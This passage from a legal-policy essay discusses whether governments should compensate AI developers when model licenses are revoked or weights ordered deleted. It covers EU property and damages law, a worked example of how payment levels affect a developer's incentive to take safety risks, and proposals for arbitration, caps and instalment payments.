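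A customer with its own copy of the model might have a stronger claim. Suppose a hospital has spent $2 million fine-tuning a model on its own machines, and the agency orders it to delete the result. The order would directly target something the hospital possesses. The hospital's claim would depend on whether its contract gave it lasting rights in the altered weights or only permission to use them while the developer had a license.

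### Property and damages in the European Union

Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when the EU deprives someone of possessions. It also allows the EU to regulate the use of property in the general interest, and does not require compensation for such regulation. An order to withdraw a model would probably count as regulating its use, since the developer keeps the weights.

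European judges have been more willing than American ones to treat a license as property, but that has not always led to compensation. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that revoking a restaurant's license to serve alcohol interfered with its possessions, but found the revocation proportionate and did not require Sweden to pay for it.

If the European Commission acts unlawfully, a developer can seek damages under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. A claim by the delivery company UPS shows how hard this is. The Commission blocked UPS's purchase of a rival in 2013, and the EU courts annulled that decision because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of an economic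 model. UPS then claimed about €1.74 billion, but the EU's General Court rejected the claim in 2022, mainly because UPS had not proved that the Commission's mistakes caused its losses.

### Should the government pay when it does not have to?

A government could pay developers even when no court would require it. A developer that expected payment might comply sooner, be less tempted to hide a copy of the weights, and report its own safety problems more readily. Paying would also discourage officials from revoking licenses carelessly, if the money came from their agency's budget.

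Compensation can make dangerous projects profitable. Suppose a model will be worth $600 million if it keeps its license. A developer can train it quickly for $400 million, with a 40% chance of revocation, or carefully for $450 million, with a 5% chance.

| Payment after revocation | Expected profit from the quick version | Expected profit from the careful version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loss of $40 million | $120 million |
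| $100 million | $0 | $125 million |
| $600 million | $200 million | $150 million |

With full compensation, the developer does better by taking the risk, because taxpayers cover the loss. In this example, it does better by being careful if the payment is $100 million, and taking the risk becomes the better choice only above about $457 million. A government could therefore pay a substantial amount without encouraging recklessness. But it would have to guess the figures in a real case, and developers would have good reason to exaggerate what their models were worth.

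Musser recommends letting companies claim compensation outside the courts. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court approved. An AI law could do the same and cap compensation based on audited training costs instead of expected profits. License fees could fund the payments, so that the industry pays for its own failures. A developer that hid test results should get no compensation.

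Buying back copies from the public would waste money, since a seller could keep another copy. A developer could do the same, so the government should pay it in instalments over several years, starting after the developer has listed every copy it knows of, and should stop paying if investigators find a copy missing from the list.
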